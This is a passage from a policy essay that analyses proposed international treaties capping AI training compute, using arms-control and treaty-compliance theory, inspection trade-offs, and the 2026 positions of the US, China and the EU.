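Countries have made such sacrifices before. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and that START I made Washington and Moscow each phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. But these were agreements among a few powers that all had something to scrap. Miotti's version would be the fairest ceiling and the best one against weapons, but also the one the leading countries would be least likely to sign. Nobody could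 enforce it against copies of open-weight models.

The MIRI draft would give smaller states a second reason to complain, unrelated to the ceiling's level. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, which could amend the agreement for all members, while the other members could only make recommendations. A "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site would need the consent of the whole council, so only the United States and China could block inspections of their own territory.

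The draft's technical body would also have to pass everything it received to both governments. If a French company declared a training run, information about its methods could reach the governments of its largest competitors. The draft includes protections for trade secrets, but a French negotiator might reasonably doubt that they would work. The council would be just as unequal under a frontier-only cap, but fewer countries would have runs to declare.

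### Depth and punishment

Researchers had noticed that states usually obey their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that most of those treaties had required little of states. They compared this to school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes because they have switched to easier music.

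They call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the punishment must be. In their example, two countries agree to lower their tariffs. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariffs for a number of periods, T. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

gain from cheating ≤ loss per period of punishment × (δ + δ² + ... + δ^T)

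Here δ is the value a country places today on a benefit one period later. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for one that never ends. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

The theory predicts that a 10^26 ceiling on AI training would need little enforcement against most countries, because they would have stayed below it anyway. Some American companies might have too. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Good compliance with such a cap would therefore be weak evidence that states would obey a lower one. A ceiling at 10^25 would require far more of the United States and China, and each would need to believe that the other could severely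 punish a violation.

The tariff model is a poor guide to what that punishment should be. A country that has been cheated on can raise its tariffs and lower them again later. Answering a forbidden training run with another would create a second forbidden model and further undermine the treaty. A trained model also stays useful for years after the cheating is discovered, whereas the gain from cheating on tariffs stops. Punishment would have to come from outside AI training, such as trade sanctions or a halt to chip supplies.

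The temptation to cheat also depends on what governments fear. Scher and colleagues regard the temptation to build superintelligence as an illusion, because they expect everyone to lose if anyone builds it. But if the fear is that AI will help terrorists make weapons, a government could benefit from cheating by training a powerful model in secret, keeping it away from terrorists and gaining an economic or military advantage. A ceiling meant to keep such help from terrorists could therefore need stronger enforcement than one that governments believed was saving them from extinction.

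### Starting small

Large treaties often begin with a few members. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) explain why founders may prefer to admit states in stages, starting with those that want the most cooperation. If the keenest states set demanding terms first, reluctant ones can't weaken them at the founding conference. Downs and colleagues tested the idea on the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements, and argue that admitting states in this order greatly eases the usual conflict between having many members and asking much of them.

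This seems to support a small founding group with a low ceiling. But the states keenest on a ceiling may not be the ones with the chips. Miotti's draft would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two enthusiastic countries that lack large clusters could bring it into force without preventing any training. The MIRI draft starts with the two countries that matter most, but both would first have to come to want a ceiling.

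The economist Scott Barrett studied a related problem, pollution treaties, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In Barrett's models, a treaty can keep many members only when cooperation gains them little over acting alone. When the gains are large, states also benefit more from staying outside while others cut pollution, so only a few remain members.

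By this logic, a 10^25 ceiling would tempt countries to stay out. If the United States and China stopped training large models, an outsider's companies could sell the world's best new models while benefiting from other countries' restraint. A 10^26 ceiling would offer outsiders less, because few of them could train a model that large.

An AI treaty has an advantage over a pollution treaty because hardly anyone can make advanced AI chips, while anyone can burn coal. Members can therefore deny outsiders the hardware they would need to exceed the ceiling. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined. The MIRI draft would normally bar members from selling chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also cut them off from cloud computing and AI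 services.

A single holdout also does more damage to an AI ceiling than to a pollution agreement. If one country in 20 keeps polluting, the cuts made by the other 19 still make the air cleaner. But if one country releases a dangerous open-weight model, people everywhere can download it, so the restraint of the other 19 prevents much less harm. A ceiling meant to limit weapons uplift therefore needs nearly every state that can cross it to join.

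### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) offers another explanation for failed negotiations. A country will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival does the same. But inspections thorough enough to show compliance may also reveal the inspected country's weaknesses to its rival. If no level of inspection provides enough assurance without revealing too much, the two sides can't make a deal, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

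This is the theory that most clearly favours a frontier-only cap. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP could concentrate on very large sites, many of which are already visible in satellite images. Under a 10^25 limit, they would also need access to many smaller sites, including some that belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies.

The MIRI draft would create the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, because its register would give the location, type and number of chips in each cluster. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips in declared facilities, where they are easier to disable. Their draft also allows members to sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort, so a Chinese general could see the register as a list of targets.

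The comparison with missile inspections, which reveal how many missiles there are, is imperfect because data centres often hold commercial secrets. An inspector who examines training code may learn how to build a better model. Technical measures could reduce this risk. Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though they concede that unequal treatment might look unfair. Inspectors would also need to see less if chips could record short digital fingerprints of their work, as Shavit proposed.

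Negotiators of earlier treaties reached compromises of this kind. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories, but could not enter the buildings. The equivalent for a data centre would be measuring its electricity use and network traffic from outside. This might reveal a 10^26 FLOP run that filled the whole site, but would be much less likely to reveal a 10^25 FLOP run that shared the site with other work.

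### What advocates and critics propose

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, because members would have supervised access to chips and reluctant countries could face sanctions. This is plausible for countries that import all their chips, but less certain for one that could make its own or that saw the treaty as a way for two powers to control an important industry.

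They write that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to halt development, and they do not claim that the coalition is close. They therefore outline stages, starting with a joint declaration, then secure communication channels and confidential yearly disclosures, and only then negotiated limits.

A reader commenting on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s explanation of its thresholds raised the objection that 10^24 FLOP is far below anything regulators consider dangerous. The reader supported the proposal but warned that critics would call it "outside the policy Overton window", the range of ideas politicians treat as acceptable. MIRI replied that its explanation had focused on safety analysis. That is a fair answer about where to set the limit, but it doesn't make the limit easier to negotiate.

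Other proposals would set a threshold without banning training above it. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could train above the threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and could have a run paused if they found the risk unacceptable. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and would also make continued development depend on evaluations.

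Such a treaty would be easier to join, because a country's companies could still hope to build larger models. It would also target weapons uplift more directly, since auditors could test whether a model helps people make a pathogen. But it would rely on tests that experts consider immature, and it would leave more room than a ban for a national institute to be lenient towards its own country's companies.

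Some researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals to build on existing summits, technical standards and voluntary codes instead. Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify countries that meet common standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The trade restrictions would give outsiders a reason to join without a ban on training.

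### Where the governments stand

The American government is the largest obstacle to either ceiling. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. A treaty that banned training at 10^25 FLOP would be a very strict form of the regulation he opposes.

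Trump has been more flexible on other occasions. Earlier that month, he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. A treaty binding both countries could in principle meet that condition. A cap at 10^26 would meet it less well than one at 10^25, because only American companies are known to have passed 10^26.

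In June 2026 the administration also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. So the government is willing to interfere with leading developers when it can decide each case itself, but a treaty would give part of that decision to China.

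China's government has called for more international cooperation on AI, but that is a much weaker commitment than supporting a ceiling. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A ceiling that let American companies keep their best models would be hard to reconcile with that position. China did agree with the United States in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but that agreement was shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms because it required little change from either side.

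The EU has the strictest rules at 10^25 FLOP but is moving towards lighter ones. It is reviewing that threshold, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A European government that wants fewer companies above a reporting threshold is unlikely to welcome a ban at the same level.

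### Ways to narrow the scope

Negotiators could try to win support for a low ceiling by exempting some developers or countries, but each exemption would leave a gap in the protection against weapons.

Universities would welcome an exemption for research, but at 10^25 FLOP it would add little support for the ceiling, since no university is known to have trained a model that large. At 10^24 it would matter more. The risk of exempting research depends on the subject. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for medical technology, even above its ceiling, and encourages research on drug discovery. That makes sense for a treaty about superintelligence, but a model trained to design drugs may also contain much information about poisons and pathogens. A treaty against weapons uplift would have to require closer scrutiny of biology and chemistry projects than of others.

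Some proposals would let a single international laboratory train models above the ceiling for all members. This could make the ceiling more attractive to countries that could never afford such a model alone. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international institute. The laboratory's models could help people make weapons as much as anyone else's could, although there would be only one set of files to protect from theft.

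Exempting small companies would be riskier, because a start-up with almost no revenue could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP and make a model as dangerous as a large company's. A limit on the number of parameters would be no better, because a developer could train a smaller model on more text.

Exempting small countries from most of the paperwork is more promising. The IAEA already suspends many of its routine requirements for states that have very little nuclear material. A compute treaty could do the same for states without large clusters, as long as they accepted the ban and reported chip imports. This would reduce the diplomatic work with little loss of safety, provided that chip makers also reported their sales so that somebody would notice when a country no longer qualified.

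Negotiators could also put most duties on the companies that host computing. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that cloud providers identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses. Because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, this approach would bring many foreign developers under the treaty without an inspection system in every country. The approach would miss developers who own their chips, including many in China, and customers who divided a run among several providers. Governments might also dislike having American companies report on their national AI programmes.

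Phased entry has the best support in treaty theory but carries the greatest risk for this purpose. Scher and colleagues mention a mild version for chips, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. A delay of weeks would do little harm, although it would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

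Phasing in the ceiling over several years would let developers keep training models above the final limit. Suppose a treaty banned training above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and lowered the limit to 10^25 two years later. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, developers would release 88 models above 10^25 in those two years, if those who had planned a run above 10^26 trained a smaller one instead. Companies would also have a reason to rush training runs before the limit fell. Any of these models that became open-weight would remain available permanently, so the treaty would need to ban open-weight releases of models above 10^25 from the first day.
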